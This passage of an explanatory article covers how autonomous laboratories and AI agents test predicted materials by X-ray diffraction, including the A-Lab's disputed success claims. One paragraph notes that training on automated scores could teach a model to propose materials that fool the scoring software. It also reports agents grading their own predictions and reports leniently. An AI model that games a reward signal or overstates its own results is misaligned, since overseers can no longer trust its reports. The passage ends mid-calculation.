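# Checking AI-Proposed Scientific Results by Physical Experiment

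## How a laboratory tests a result proposed by AI

Artificial intelligence systems now propose materials nobody has made, molecules that might work as drugs, and explanations of what a gene does. Each proposal is a prediction, which a laboratory tests by making the material or setting up the conditions and measuring the result. In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry out most of them. Increasingly that software is an agent, an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions. It may pick the recipe, run the instruments, write the code that analyses the data, and then decide whether the data support the original prediction. The reliability of that decision depends on every earlier step and on which claim the experiment was able to test.

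Automated testing of machine-made hypotheses is about two decades old. Adam, a robot scientist that entered service at the end of 2005, worked on yeast. Its software proposed which genes encode certain enzymes, and its robot arms grew strains lacking those genes to see whether their growth changed. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam tested 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12, and that people then checked three of the 12 by hand. Adam's successor, Eve, screened compounds for drug discovery, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces today's self-driving laboratories back to Eve. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) describes Coscientist, a 2023 system built on the language model GPT-4 that combined internet search, instrument manuals, code execution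 and control of laboratory robots.

### From prediction to sample

One example is Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. The Materials Project, a public database of known and computed crystals, listed it as a predicted material. The A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Berkeley, chose it as a target, the material or outcome an experiment is meant to produce. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) later reviewed the A-Lab's data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*.

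The prediction specified the arrangement of the atoms as well as the formula. In the rock-salt structure, which table salt has, two kinds of atom alternate along all three directions of a cube. The computed Mg₃NiO₄ follows this pattern, with oxygen as one kind and metal as the other. Nickel sits at the corners of the cube and magnesium at the centres of the faces. A crystal in which each element has its own sites is ordered. In a disordered crystal, two or more elements share a set of sites at random. For example, sodium chloride and potassium chloride can crystallise together, with sodium and potassium scattered over the same positions. A crystallographer can then give only the probability of finding either one at a particular position.

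An error can occur here, before synthesis begins. Leeman and colleagues point out that the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds of this sort. A search of it will therefore return ordered crystals even for elements that in practice mix at random.

The laboratory then needs a recipe: which powders to mix, how hot to bake them and for how long. A bad recipe can make a correct prediction look wrong, and Leeman and colleagues acknowledge that a different route might still yield the ordered crystal of Mg₃NiO₄. A small change in temperature can decide the result. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) built SynAgent, an agent that runs on the language model GPT-5.5, and had it grow thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. The agent controlled only the temperature of the surface on which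 the film grows, and its starting hypothesis was that 600 °C would be close to ideal. The films grown at 600 °C and, later, at 630 °C had practically no internal order. At 650 °C the measure of order was 54.9, not far below the campaign's best value of 61.6, at 670 °C. A laboratory that stopped after the first film would have wrongly recorded the material as a failure.

The robots then run the experiment. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab at night, as powders in crucibles pass through centrifuges and ovens to an X-ray instrument. If a rack jams or a sample spills, the line stops and a sleeping graduate student gets an alert. These faults mostly cause delays. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists others that are harder to detect, including silent failures, contamination, gradual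 drift and swapped samples.

Engineers can guard against some laboratory faults. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, a Chinese news report by 张 (2026), says that Google's laboratory agent keeps a running digital copy of the workbench, including the liquid in each well and the stock of pipette tips, and that the software checks for collisions and empty draws before a robot moves. A contaminated reagent could still look normal in such a copy.

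A run without faults can also produce a mixture. Oxide powders often react incompletely, leaving several phases (crystalline substances, each with its own structure) in the crucible. Measuring the overall composition does little to reveal this, because most methods average over the whole sample. For example, a mixture of three parts unreacted magnesium oxide and one part unreacted nickel oxide has exactly the composition Mg₃NiO₄.

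### The measurement

A person or a program has to interpret an instrument's signal to learn about the sample. Adam's instruments measured how cloudy each yeast culture was, which indicated how much the yeast had grown and, in turn, what a gene did. When OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design experiments for a robotic laboratory, they chose a protein that glows green because its signal is fast and unambiguous, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Solid materials rarely produce such a convenient signal. Laboratories usually test them with powder X-ray diffraction (XRD), in which a powder scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged.

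A crystal consists of a small box of atoms, the unit cell, repeated in every direction, and the repetition stacks the atoms into parallel planes. X-rays have wavelengths comparable to the gaps between those planes. When a beam strikes the stack, each plane reflects a little of it, and the part that reflects from a deeper plane travels further. At most angles the reflected waves fall out of step and cancel. They reinforce one another only where the extra distance is a whole number of wavelengths, a condition known as Bragg's law:

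nλ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the gap between planes, θ is the angle between the beam and the planes, and n is a whole number. A powder contains many tiny crystals in every orientation, so some always meet the beam at the right angle. The detector sweeps through the angles and records a curve, with a peak wherever a set of planes satisfies Bragg's law. By convention, the horizontal axis shows 2θ, the angle through which the beam has turned.

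In a cubic crystal with cell edge a, the gap d between planes is a/√(h² + k² + l²), where the whole numbers h, k and l label the set of planes. The structure file for the Mg₃NiO₄ sample gives a cell edge of 4.203 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Copper, the usual X-ray source in laboratory instruments, emits X-rays with a wavelength of 1.5406 ångströms. The planes labelled 200 are parallel to a face of the cube and half a cell apart, so d is 2.1015 ångströms. Bragg's law with n = 1 gives sin θ = 1.5406/(2 × 2.1015) = 0.3665. So θ is 21.5 degrees, and the peak appears at 43.0 degrees on the 2θ axis.

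The 200 peak appears whether or not the magnesium and nickel are ordered, but the 100 peak, at 21.1 degrees, appears only if they are. The 100 peak comes from planes one unit cell apart, and halfway between each pair lies another plane, whose reflection is half a wavelength out of phase. If the metals mix at random, all these planes are the same on average and the reflections cancel completely. In the ordered crystal, planes with equal parts of magnesium and nickel alternate with planes whose only metal is magnesium, so the reflections cancel only partly and a peak remains. Leeman and colleagues note that the measured pattern has no 100 peak.

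*A self-learning scientific agent for X-ray diffraction* (2026) gives the standard account of what peaks show: their positions constrain the spacing of the planes, their intensities reflect the arrangement of the atoms and the amount of each phase, and their shapes reflect the grains and the instrument. But different causes can have similar effects. Pure magnesium oxide, with a cell edge of 4.214 ångströms, has its 200 peak at 42.9 degrees; nickel oxide, at 4.1718 ångströms, has it at 43.3. The peak for a random mixture of the two falls in between, roughly in proportion to its composition, and a cell edge of 4.203 ångströms corresponds to about one nickel atom for every three of magnesium. The peak's position therefore agrees with the target's formula but doesn't show whether the magnesium and nickel atoms are ordered. A powder that sits slightly too high or too low in its holder also shifts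 the peaks.

### Fitting a model to the pattern

A real pattern may have dozens of peaks, many of them overlapping and some belonging to impurities. Chemists usually analyse it by Rietveld refinement. The analyst, or a program, supplies a model that lists the phases and gives the unit cell and atomic positions of each. Software calculates the pattern this model would produce, compares it with the measured one point by point, and adjusts the cell edges, the amount of each phase, the peak widths and other quantities until the two curves match as closely as possible. The software cannot add a phase that is missing from the list, so if the true phase is absent, it will adjust the wrong ones to fit.

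The customary score for the outcome is the weighted profile residual:

Rwp = √[ Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − cᵢ)² / Σ wᵢyᵢ² ]

In this formula, yᵢ is the measured intensity at point i, cᵢ is the calculated intensity, and the weight wᵢ is one divided by the square of the uncertainty in yᵢ. A perfect match would score zero, but noise keeps even a correct model's score above roughly √[ N / Σ wᵢyᵢ² ], where N is the number of points in the pattern. A fit that reaches this level has extracted about as much information as the data contain.

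A low Rwp means that the calculated curve runs close to the measured one, but the model can still be wrong, partly because of how Rwp is calculated. Suppose, leaving noise aside, that every point of a pattern has 100 counts and the model misses each by 20. With weights of 1/yᵢ, which suit a detector that counts X-rays one at a time, Rwp is 20 per cent. If every point also has a flat background of 900 counts, which the software fits perfectly, the model still misses by 20 counts everywhere, but Rwp drops to 2 per cent. Similarly, an error in a weak peak can have little effect on Rwp, even though a weak peak is sometimes all that distinguishes an ordered crystal from a disordered one.

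Extra adjustable quantities can also make a model look better than it is, because at the best fit they can lower Rwp but never raise it. When two models fit about equally well, Leeman and colleagues therefore advise choosing the more symmetrical one, which has fewer such quantities. They also point out that different structures can produce identical powder patterns, in which case no score can distinguish the structures. A sound model can score well above its floor even with excellent data, because a long measurement reduces the noise and exposes small flaws in the assumed shape of the peaks. Crystallographers therefore look at the plotted curves and ask whether the model makes chemical sense before they put much trust in the number.

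Interpretation goes wrong in biology for a similar reason. Adam's software concluded that a yeast gene, YIL033C, encodes the enzyme glutaminase, and growth tests with 11 nutrients supported this. Sparkes and colleagues count the conclusion as an error. The gene encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could account for the same growth, though they add that the gene may do both jobs. Adam's model of yeast could not represent that kind of regulation, so testing more nutrients of the same sort would probably not have exposed the problem.

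A control, a comparison sample that shows what the signal looks like without the claimed effect, can catch some mistakes of this kind. In a screen involving the protein myoglobin, Google's agent rated a new molecule as an improvement. According to 张, controls added later showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target.

### The verdict

"Confirmed" can mean at least four things: that the experiment made something, that the product has the predicted structure, that it is new, and that it has the predicted property. For Mg₃NiO₄, the furnace produced a crystalline oxide, but the missing 100 peak counts against the predicted structure. On novelty, Leeman and colleagues conclude that the product belongs to a series of mixed magnesium and nickel oxides that chemists have studied for many years. A diffraction pattern does not measure a property such as catalytic activity, which would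 need its own test.

Novelty is the exception, because no instrument can detect it. To judge it, a laboratory has to compare the material with the record of known materials and decide how large a difference makes it new. Mixed crystals of sodium and potassium chloride with 10 and 20 per cent potassium, for example, might count as different materials for one purpose and the same material for another. Leeman and colleagues ask anyone who claims a new material to explain how it relates to the known ones.

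Before growing each film, SynAgent predicted the ratio between the heights of two diffraction peaks, which shows how well lithium and cobalt have separated into alternating layers. Afterwards, it marked the prediction as supported if the predicted and measured ratios both indicated success or both indicated failure, however far apart they were. It counted 15 of 18 predictions as supported and 3 as refuted.

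The tally alone means little, because some of the predictions were safe. Once the film at 600 °C had failed and the one at 700 °C had succeeded, a prediction of failure at 250 °C was almost certain to be right. The refuted predictions were more useful. At 650 °C the agent had predicted a ratio of 0.2, but the measured ratio was 54.9, and that result led it to the best growing conditions of the campaign. Takahara and colleagues acknowledge that the verdicts rest on the language model's own reasoning, and that its prior knowledge can also enter through the analysis code it writes. They propose review by people or by separate validation agents.

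They also acknowledge that the agent tested each temperature only once. A replicate is a repetition of an experiment or measurement, and its value depends on whether it repeats the reading, the sample, the batch or the whole experiment in another laboratory. Without replicates, the difference between 60.2 at 660 °C and 61.6 at 670 °C may be ordinary run-to-run variation.

SynAgent had a second modality, electron microscopy. A modality is a kind of measurement based on its own physical principle. All the films grown below 650 °C looked equally bad by the diffraction ratio, but electron microscope images separated them into two groups. Films grown at up to 320 °C were nearly featureless, while those grown at 400 °C and above were dotted with bright particles. The images could not show what the particles were made of.

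How much a measurement should change a verdict depends on the prior and the likelihood ratio. The prior is what one believes about the possible answers before taking the measurement into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. Suppose a chemist starts at four to one in favour of ordered Mg₃NiO₄, finds no 100 peak, and judges its absence to be fifty times more probable if the metals are disordered. The odds are then twelve and a half to one in favour of disorder. Both structures produce the 200 peak at 43.0 degrees at almost the same strength, so its likelihood ratio is close to one and it barely changes the odds, however sharp it is.

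Sometimes no peak in a diffraction pattern clearly distinguishes the claimed structure from an alternative. Tin and antimony atoms, for example, differ by a single electron and scatter X-rays almost identically, so a crystal in which they take separate sites can have nearly the same pattern as one in which they mix at random. If diffraction is the only evidence, the test of whether the atoms are ordered is inconclusive, meaning that the data do not separate the claimed result from at least one credible alternative.

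## The case for letting automated measurement decide

Some builders of autonomous laboratories want software to judge the results as well as run the experiment, because persuasion cannot change a measurement. A well-written paper can win over a reviewer, and a confident answer can win over the person rating a chatbot, but neither changes the angle at which a crystal reflects X-rays. Periodic Labs, which is building AI scientists and laboratories for them to run, holds this view. In its launch statement, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), the company calls intelligence "necessary, but not sufficient" and argues that new knowledge comes when ideas are found to agree with reality. An eWeek article on the company's $300 million in funding quotes a blunter version: "Unless you have an experiment in the loop, we're just thinking."

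Speed is another reason to let automated measurement decide. The A-Lab at Berkeley ran 355 experiments in 17 days, or about 21 a day. It needed each result before it could choose the next recipe, including at night and on weekends, so waiting for a person would have left the furnaces idle. One crystallographer could perhaps read 21 patterns in a day, and the A-Lab's scientists did later analyse patterns by hand, but with ten such laboratories the reading alone would be full-time work for a team.

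Periodic also wants to train its AI on the results. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. Chatbot developers have often based the reward on which answers people prefer. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* quotes the company's plan to replace those preferences with "a physical reward function" in which "the ground truth is the experiment". The model would propose a recipe, robots would carry it out, and software would turn the measurement into a score.

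Failed experiments would be useful in such a scheme. Periodic notes in its launch statement that negative results are seldom published, so a model trained only on the literature has few to learn from. The venture capital firm a16z, which has a financial interest in the company, adds in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that some published measurements, such as those of the energy a compound releases or absorbs as it forms, are too noisy to train on.

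Mathematics is the encouraging precedent. In October 2026, 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* reported that OpenAI had released 722 mathematics manuscripts at once, some with proofs that a computer can check line by line. According to its headline, Liam Fedus, a founder of Periodic, thinks AI should go to the laboratory next. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) explains why this move is hard. A mathematical program can generate huge numbers of candidates because checking each one costs almost nothing, but in biomedicine each test is slow and expensive and gives only partial information.

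The partial information is a bigger problem for a reward than the expense. A proof checker returns a yes or a no, whereas a diffractometer returns a curve, which a program has to turn into a score. Suppose the program recognises 95 per cent of real successes but also credits 10 per cent of failures. If one recipe in ten works, a thousand experiments will earn 95 deserved rewards and 90 undeserved ones. Training could average out much of this error if it were random, but a program that misreads one pattern will tend to misread similar patterns in the same way, so the model could learn to propose materials that mislead the program. A persuasive argument cannot change the measurement, but the case for automated verdicts still depends heavily on how well the software interprets it.

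### The A-Lab's pipeline

The A-Lab was using automated verdicts by 2023. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) argue that computers predict materials faster than chemists can make them, and that robots alone cannot close this gap. The laboratory must also interpret its own data and act on them. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who co-authored the paper, went on to found Periodic with Fedus, and the two discuss the idea of nature as a reward function in The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*.

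The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) describes how the team chose its targets. Software took entries from the Materials Project that had no counterpart in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, which catalogues experimental structures. It kept those that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly so, which the team cross-checked against a similar database from Google DeepMind. It also dropped entries containing toxic, radioactive or very rare elements, and compositions that appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes from more than 24,000 publications. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 seemed likely to survive in air. The scientists picked the final targets by hand, based on which starting powders were easy to get.

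For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five new recipes by analogy with similar materials, and a second model suggested a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, baked them for four hours, ground the product and scanned it for eight minutes.

The software had to recognise targets that had no measured pattern, so the team simulated their patterns from the computed structures. In the supplement to the corrected paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues compare 11,519 computed structures with their measured counterparts and find that the calculations overestimate the volume of the unit cell by 4.32 per cent on average. They trained neural networks to correct the volumes, which reduced the average error on a test set of 1,152 structures from 4.02 to 1.78 per cent.

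The remaining error of 1.78 per cent in volume still matters. In a cubic crystal, it is about 0.6 per cent in the cell edge, which moves a peak near 43 degrees by a little over a quarter of a degree, compared with about 0.6 degrees without the correction. For comparison, the (200) peaks of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide are less than half a degree apart. Later in the analysis, the software could adjust the cell edges to fit the data, and it reset them only if they changed by more than 10 per cent. The A-Lab needed some freedom to adjust them because its predictions were inexact, but that freedom made a peak's position weaker evidence for the target.

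A neural network then proposed which phases the sample contained. The team trained a separate network for each target, using the target's computed structure and the measured structures in the catalogue that shared its elements. From each structure, the team simulated 200 patterns with realistic flaws, such as strained crystals, stray impurity peaks and grains that tend to lie the same way. For each new pattern, the software ran the network 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections switched off, and took the most frequent result. The confidence was the percentage of runs that gave that result. But the network could only return phases on its list, so if the true phase was missing, it could still return a wrong one with high confidence.

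Next, a small agent checked the proposal by Rietveld refinement. It had been trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for lowering Rwp and penalised it for crashing the refinement software or taking many steps without improvement. It trained on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃. The team then tried it on three mixtures of lithium carbonate and manganese dioxide, and it recovered the true proportions, 56 and 44 per cent by weight, reasonably well. This is a fair test of whether the agent can measure proportions when it has the right phases, but not of whether it notices a wrong phase, which the reward did not encourage it to look for. People took over when the automated refinement fitted badly, so a wrong model that fitted well was more dangerous.

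The refinement gave the proportion of each phase by weight, and a recipe succeeded if the target made up more than half of the product. If no recipe from the literature succeeded, an active-learning program, which uses past results to choose the next experiment, suggested others. In the search for the phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉, every decision relied on a diffraction pattern that software had read. The first four recipes produced glassy samples at 1,100 °C, probably because the powders had melted. At 800 °C the same powders formed two simpler phosphates, and the reaction stalled because turning those into the target would release very little energy. The program looked for starting powders that might avoid these phosphates. One combination formed a different intermediate, which would release nearly ten times as much energy when it turned into the target, and at 1,000 °C it gave a product that was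 75 per cent target.

### What the A-Lab achieved

Szymanski and colleagues first reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of its 58 targets (71 per cent) and that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously described making 52 of the 58. They later lowered the success count and removed the word "novel" from the title. Recipes modelled on the literature produced 35 of the original 41 successes. Active learning improved the yield of nine targets, six of which had started at zero. The automated run failed to make 17 targets, including Mg₃NiO₄, but the scientists reported obtaining that compound after regrinding the sample by hand and heating it again.

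Some of the A-Lab's failures are good evidence that experiment should judge predictions. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead. The calculations had rated LaMnO₃ as highly unstable, although chemists have often made it. The team concluded that the computed energy of LaMnO₃ was probably wrong, and that with a better value La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would no longer look stable. Further searching in the same database would not have exposed the error. Szymanski and colleagues hope the A-Lab can serve as an "experimental oracle" for such predictions.

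The successes are harder to interpret, because the A-Lab stopped working on a target once the software reported that a sample was more than half target material. If the software missed a real success, the laboratory would usually try again, but if it mistook a failure for a success, the target was counted as made. The laboratory tried about six recipes per target. If the software had wrongly credited 5 per cent of failures, and the errors were independent, a target that none of six recipes could make would have had a 26 per cent chance of being counted as made.

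The 50 per cent threshold also suits a search better than a claim of discovery. A chemist improving a recipe wants to know whether most of the product is the target, and can deal with the by-products later. But a sample that is 45 per cent other phases has many peaks that do not belong to the target, and the more of these peaks there are, the easier it is to fit a wrong phase to some of them.

The A-Lab became quite dependable as a machine. Szymanski and colleagues report that it processed 2,455 samples over a year and a half with an average exception rate of about 3.9 per cent. An exception is a fault that stops a task until somebody deals with it, and 89 per cent of them were mechanical, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up. The exception rate fell over time as the team extended the software to handle more kinds of fault. The laboratory lost about 0.5 per cent of its samples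 to broken crucibles. This record supports the claim that robots can run such experiments with little supervision. It doesn't show whether the verdicts were right, because a program that misreads a clean diffraction pattern doesn't raise an exception.

### Automated interpretation in 2026

By 2026 the software for reading diffraction patterns had improved considerably. *A self-learning scientific agent for X-ray diffraction* introduces Gan Jiang, an agent in which a language model plans the analysis and conventional programs do the calculations. One program compares the peaks with a library of about 102,000 crystal structures, another separates mixtures, and others do the refinement. Fixed rules that the language model cannot override determine whether a candidate is acceptable.

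Gan Jiang also revises its own written procedures. In one training run, changing several groups of quantities at once made a fit worse, so the revised procedure changes one group at a time. Starting from instructions written by experts, the revisions raised the average refinement score with the program FullProf from 46.90 to 72.38 on samples not used in the revision. The score measures how closely the curves agree, not the percentage of structures the agent got right, and a failed run counts as zero.

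Identification has its own benchmark, which uses patterns from three sources. MP500 contains patterns simulated from crystal structures, RRUFF contains measured patterns from minerals, and opXRD contains measured patterns from an open collection of laboratory data. For single-phase samples, "top-1 accuracy" is the share of patterns for which the agent's first suggestion matches the reference structure. For mixtures, the strictest measure requires the agent to identify every phase and no extra ones.

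| Source | Single-phase patterns | Top-1 accuracy without composition | Top-1 accuracy with composition | Mixtures fully correct, without / with the elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP500 | 10,000, simulated | 96.30% | 99.90% | 22.80% / 69.70% |
| RRUFF | 1,164, measured | 81.78% | 92.16% | 15.90% / 38.20% |
| opXRD | 880, measured | 40.83% | 48.93% | 3.10% / 8.20% |

The scores fall as the patterns become more like those from an ordinary laboratory. The simulated patterns include noise, background and small shifts, but they are computed from ideal crystals. In a real sample, strain, absorption and the orientation of the grains can all alter the peaks. Many opXRD patterns also cover only part of the usual range of angles, so a peak needed to identify the structure may not have been recorded, and better software cannot recover it. Allowing Gan Jiang five suggestions instead of one raises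 its opXRD score only from 40.83 to 44.19 per cent, so when its first suggestion is wrong, the right one is seldom among the next four.

A laboratory that makes its own samples knows which elements it put in, so the scores obtained when composition is given are more relevant to it. But its products are often mixtures, and the results for mixtures are much weaker. The benchmark's mixtures are also simpler than real ones, because a computer made them by adding single-phase patterns together.

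All these scores measure how well the agent finds a known answer. The library draws on the same three sources as the test patterns, so it usually contained the right structure. But when an autonomous laboratory tries to make something new, the product may match no structure in any library. Gan Jiang can reject a candidate that leaves peaks unexplained, but the paper describes acceptance as a sign of "profile consistency, not structural uniqueness".

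The next-best system in the single-phase tests was AutoXRD, which scored 58.00, 58.47 and 26.45 per cent on the three sources when it had no composition to work with. *AutoXRD* (Wu and Sun, 2027), a paper for a February 2027 conference, describes a design that directly addresses the weakness of Rwp. Before each structured refinement step, the language model has to predict what the step will do. For example, if every peak is slightly too far to the right and the model attributes this to the instrument's zero point, it must predict how much the offset will shrink when the software corrects the zero. Ordinary refinement software then does the calculation, and fixed rules determine whether to keep the result. Even if Rwp falls, the rules reject the step if the offset does not shrink as predicted, if the new model is physically impossible in some new way, or if the share of unexplained peaks rises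 by more than 0.02.

Wu and Sun tested ten language models in this framework on 100 questions about diffraction and 34 complete analyses of measured data. Over 1,340 runs, the models averaged 57.8 out of 100, with 61.9 on the questions and 53.7 on the complete analyses. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest at 81.1, narrowly ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra at 79.4. Sol also graded the written reports, including its own, and those grades made up 30 per cent of the score for a complete analysis. This makes its lead over Terra open to doubt but hardly affects the overall results.

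The models were much better at reviewing a finished refinement than at carrying one out. They averaged 81.0 on deciding whether to accept a result, but only 33.0 on working out the proportions of the phases, which the A-Lab's threshold depended on. In one review, however, nine of the ten models accepted a fit with a lower Rwp even though a new, unexplained peak had appeared. In indexing, which means working out the unit cell from the positions of the peaks, 90 per cent of runs passed the checks on execution and physical plausibility, but the average score for numerical accuracy was 26.9 out of 100.

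Later models will probably do better, and the fixed checks already help. When Wu and Sun gave GPT-5.6 Luna explicit checks for accepting results, its score on the relevant questions rose from 72.5 to 90.0. So the most promising version of the automated verdict may be one where the language model suggests explanations but cannot approve them.

Shin, Bridges and colleagues (2026) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have tried to automate more of the expert's judgement. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* presents AgentBuild, their method for building an agent to a scientist's specification. The scientist writes a marking scheme, a set of practice cases with model reports, and reference notes. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 performs the refinement, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, marks the work and rewrites the agent's instructions and code. The cycle repeats until the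 agent meets all eleven criteria in every case. The agent must also look at plots of the fit, as a crystallographer would.

Most of the cases used a single powder, a lithium lanthanum zirconium oxide for batteries, which the group scanned for between 87 seconds and four hours. By the seventh round the agent passed all four cases then in use: two standard materials, and the oxide scanned for about one minute and for 30 minutes. It failed on the four-hour scan because, although the fit was plausible, with an Rwp of 5.78 per cent, it had adjusted quantities that should have stayed fixed under the protocol. Of three scans it had not practised on, it passed the three-minute and one-hour scans and failed the ten-minute one.

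The ten-minute failure is a problem for fully automatic checking. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the report full marks for its chemistry and its treatment of uncertainty, while simple programs that checked the phases, proportions and fit statistics gave it the lowest marks in the results. Shin and colleagues think the analysis was sound and the programs could not find the information they needed in the text. If so, the automatic check rejected good work because of its format. The Rwp for this scan was 14.93 per cent, more than twice the figure for the four-hour scan of the same powder. A laboratory that accepted only results below a fixed Rwp might well have rejected it too, largely because of its short counting time.

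AgentBuild's tests began with a clean sample of a known material. Shin and colleagues have yet to test the agent on identifying phases, analysing mixtures or modelling weak impurities. The A-Lab's software had to identify phases, often in mixtures, before it could determine whether a target was present.

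## The case for ruling out known alternatives first

A diffraction pattern can fit the target well and still come from something else, so chemists at Princeton University and University College London (UCL) argue that anyone claiming a new material must show that it explains the data better than known materials do. They made this argument in response to the A-Lab. VentureBeat reported that Robert Palgrave of UCL raised objections on X within days of the A-Lab paper's publication, and also wrote to *Nature*, which had published it. According to Chemistry World (2024), Leslie Schoop of Princeton then proposed a more complete analysis, which became the critique by Leeman and colleagues.

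Leeman and colleagues object mainly to positive testing, which means looking only for evidence that would support a hypothesis. This can be reasonable when only one hypothesis is worth considering, but heating mixed powders nearly always leaves several. Suppose a chemist heats three elements, X, Y and Z, hoping to make XYZ. The product might instead be a mixture of XY, XZ and YZ, or a different compound of all three, such as XY₂Z₄. It might also contain unreacted starting material or a contaminant. Leeman and colleagues want the chemist to test every known material that could realistically form under the conditions used, and to claim a new one only if the known ones fail to account for the diffraction pattern.

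The A-Lab's neural network could choose known phases, but if it chose the target and the target fitted acceptably, the software didn't have to compare it with the next-best candidate.

The critics' standard puts the burden of proof on whoever claims novelty. They justify this by Occam's razor, arguing that if known materials adequately explain the evidence, there is no need to conclude that a new one has formed. This rule governs what chemists should claim, and following it can lead them to misidentify what they made. Some ordered crystals have nearly the same diffraction pattern as a known disordered relative. A chemist who had made one of these ordered crystals would have to treat it as the known material until another measurement distinguished the two.

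### What makes a material new

The A-Lab team chose targets that were in the Materials Project but not in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD). Leeman and colleagues mostly accept this test of novelty for the sake of argument, but they point out that many known compounds are missing from the ICSD, especially disordered ones. They also noticed that many targets had the same framework and nearly the same formula as a known disordered crystal. The only difference was that the prediction put the metals on separate sites. To show that such a target is new, a chemist has to show that the metals are on separate sites, because the known material has the same framework.

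The critics argue that the ordering matters because it affects what a material does. In spinels, a large family of oxides, the magnetic and electrical behaviour depends on how far the metals have swapped sites. The critics' argument is weaker if the experiment was only meant to test whether a calculation can pick out compositions that form a single crystal. A disordered product would then be a partial success, though not a discovery if chemists had already made it.

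Molecular compounds are easier to tell apart than inorganic solids. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved in the dispute, told Chemistry World that changing a molecular compound's composition usually changes its crystal structure obviously. An inorganic solid can take in a substitute element at random and keep the same overall structure. She observed that many of the A-Lab's products had identical patterns because they were variants of the same compound.

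Diffraction is a poor way to check which elements a solid contains, so Leeman and colleagues recommend measuring a new material's composition as well as its structure. Several chemical societies already require both. A composition measurement is only reliable on a nearly pure sample, and they say the A-Lab's 50 per cent purity threshold is out of line with normal practice.

### Four kinds of error

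Leeman and colleagues re-examined 43 products. The A-Lab team had classed 36 of them as successes and seven as partial successes, in which the target made up less than half the sample. Leeman's group found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 successes.

| Error | Successes affected, out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support the claim | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆: several significant peaks unexplained |
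| The structure was changed to match the pattern | 8 | MgCuP₂O₇: predicted with magnesium and copper on separate sites, fitted with them mixed |
| No evidence of the predicted ordering, although a known disordered version exists | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆: a known mineral-type structure with magnesium and nickel mixed fits adequately |
| The identification is right, but the material is already known | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆: reported in 1993 |

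The counts add up to 53 because some samples had more than one error. The exception was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the phosphate for which the A-Lab's active-learning program had found a better recipe. In the supplement to the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues note that mineralogists described it as a natural mineral in 2023, after the A-Lab paper was submitted. Leeman and colleagues conclude that the A-Lab correctly made three of its 58 targets, or 5 per cent, and none of them was new by the time the paper appeared.

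The 24 cases without evidence of ordering differ in whether the data count against it. For Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, they do. In an ordered crystal, the peak at 18.4 degrees would be 59 per cent as strong as the pattern's strongest peak, compared with 33 per cent in the known disordered crystal, and the ordered model clearly overestimated the measured peak. For MgTi₂NiO₆, the two structures have such similar patterns that the critics think they would be hard to tell apart even with a very careful measurement. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would reveal the ordering lies at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10. In these last two cases, the data neither support the claim nor show that it is false.

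The re-analysis has weaknesses. Leeman and colleagues worked from the plots in the A-Lab's supplement. Their digitising software had trouble finding the dots that marked the measurements, so they traced the fitted curve and the difference curve and added the two. They did not know the instrument settings and had to estimate the peak shapes. They acknowledge that the recovered data are worse than the originals and that their fits are not definitive. They also refined only some of the alternatives, and for many of the phosphates they stopped at a preliminary match with known compounds.

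A strong unexplained peak would still stand out after known alternatives had been considered, but a small difference in peak height might not. An explanation that combines several known phases can also fit better simply because it has more adjustable quantities. The critics used four phases to explain the Ba₂ZrSnO₆ pattern, so some improvement over a single-phase fit was to be expected. Their explanation is still plausible, because two of the four phases were powders that had gone into the crucible and the other two were known compounds of the same elements.

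### Mg₃NiO₄ worked through

Mg₃NiO₄ is a good test case because its ordering would be easy to see. The number of electrons in each atom gives a rough idea of how strong the missing 100 peak, near 21.1 degrees, should have been. Magnesium has 12, nickel 28 and oxygen 8. The unit cell contains one nickel atom, three magnesium atoms and four oxygen atoms, and for the 200 peak they all scatter in step:

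28 + (3 × 12) + (4 × 8) = 96

For the 100 peak, the four oxygen atoms cancel one another. One magnesium atom scatters in step with the nickel and two scatter against it, which leaves

28 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 16

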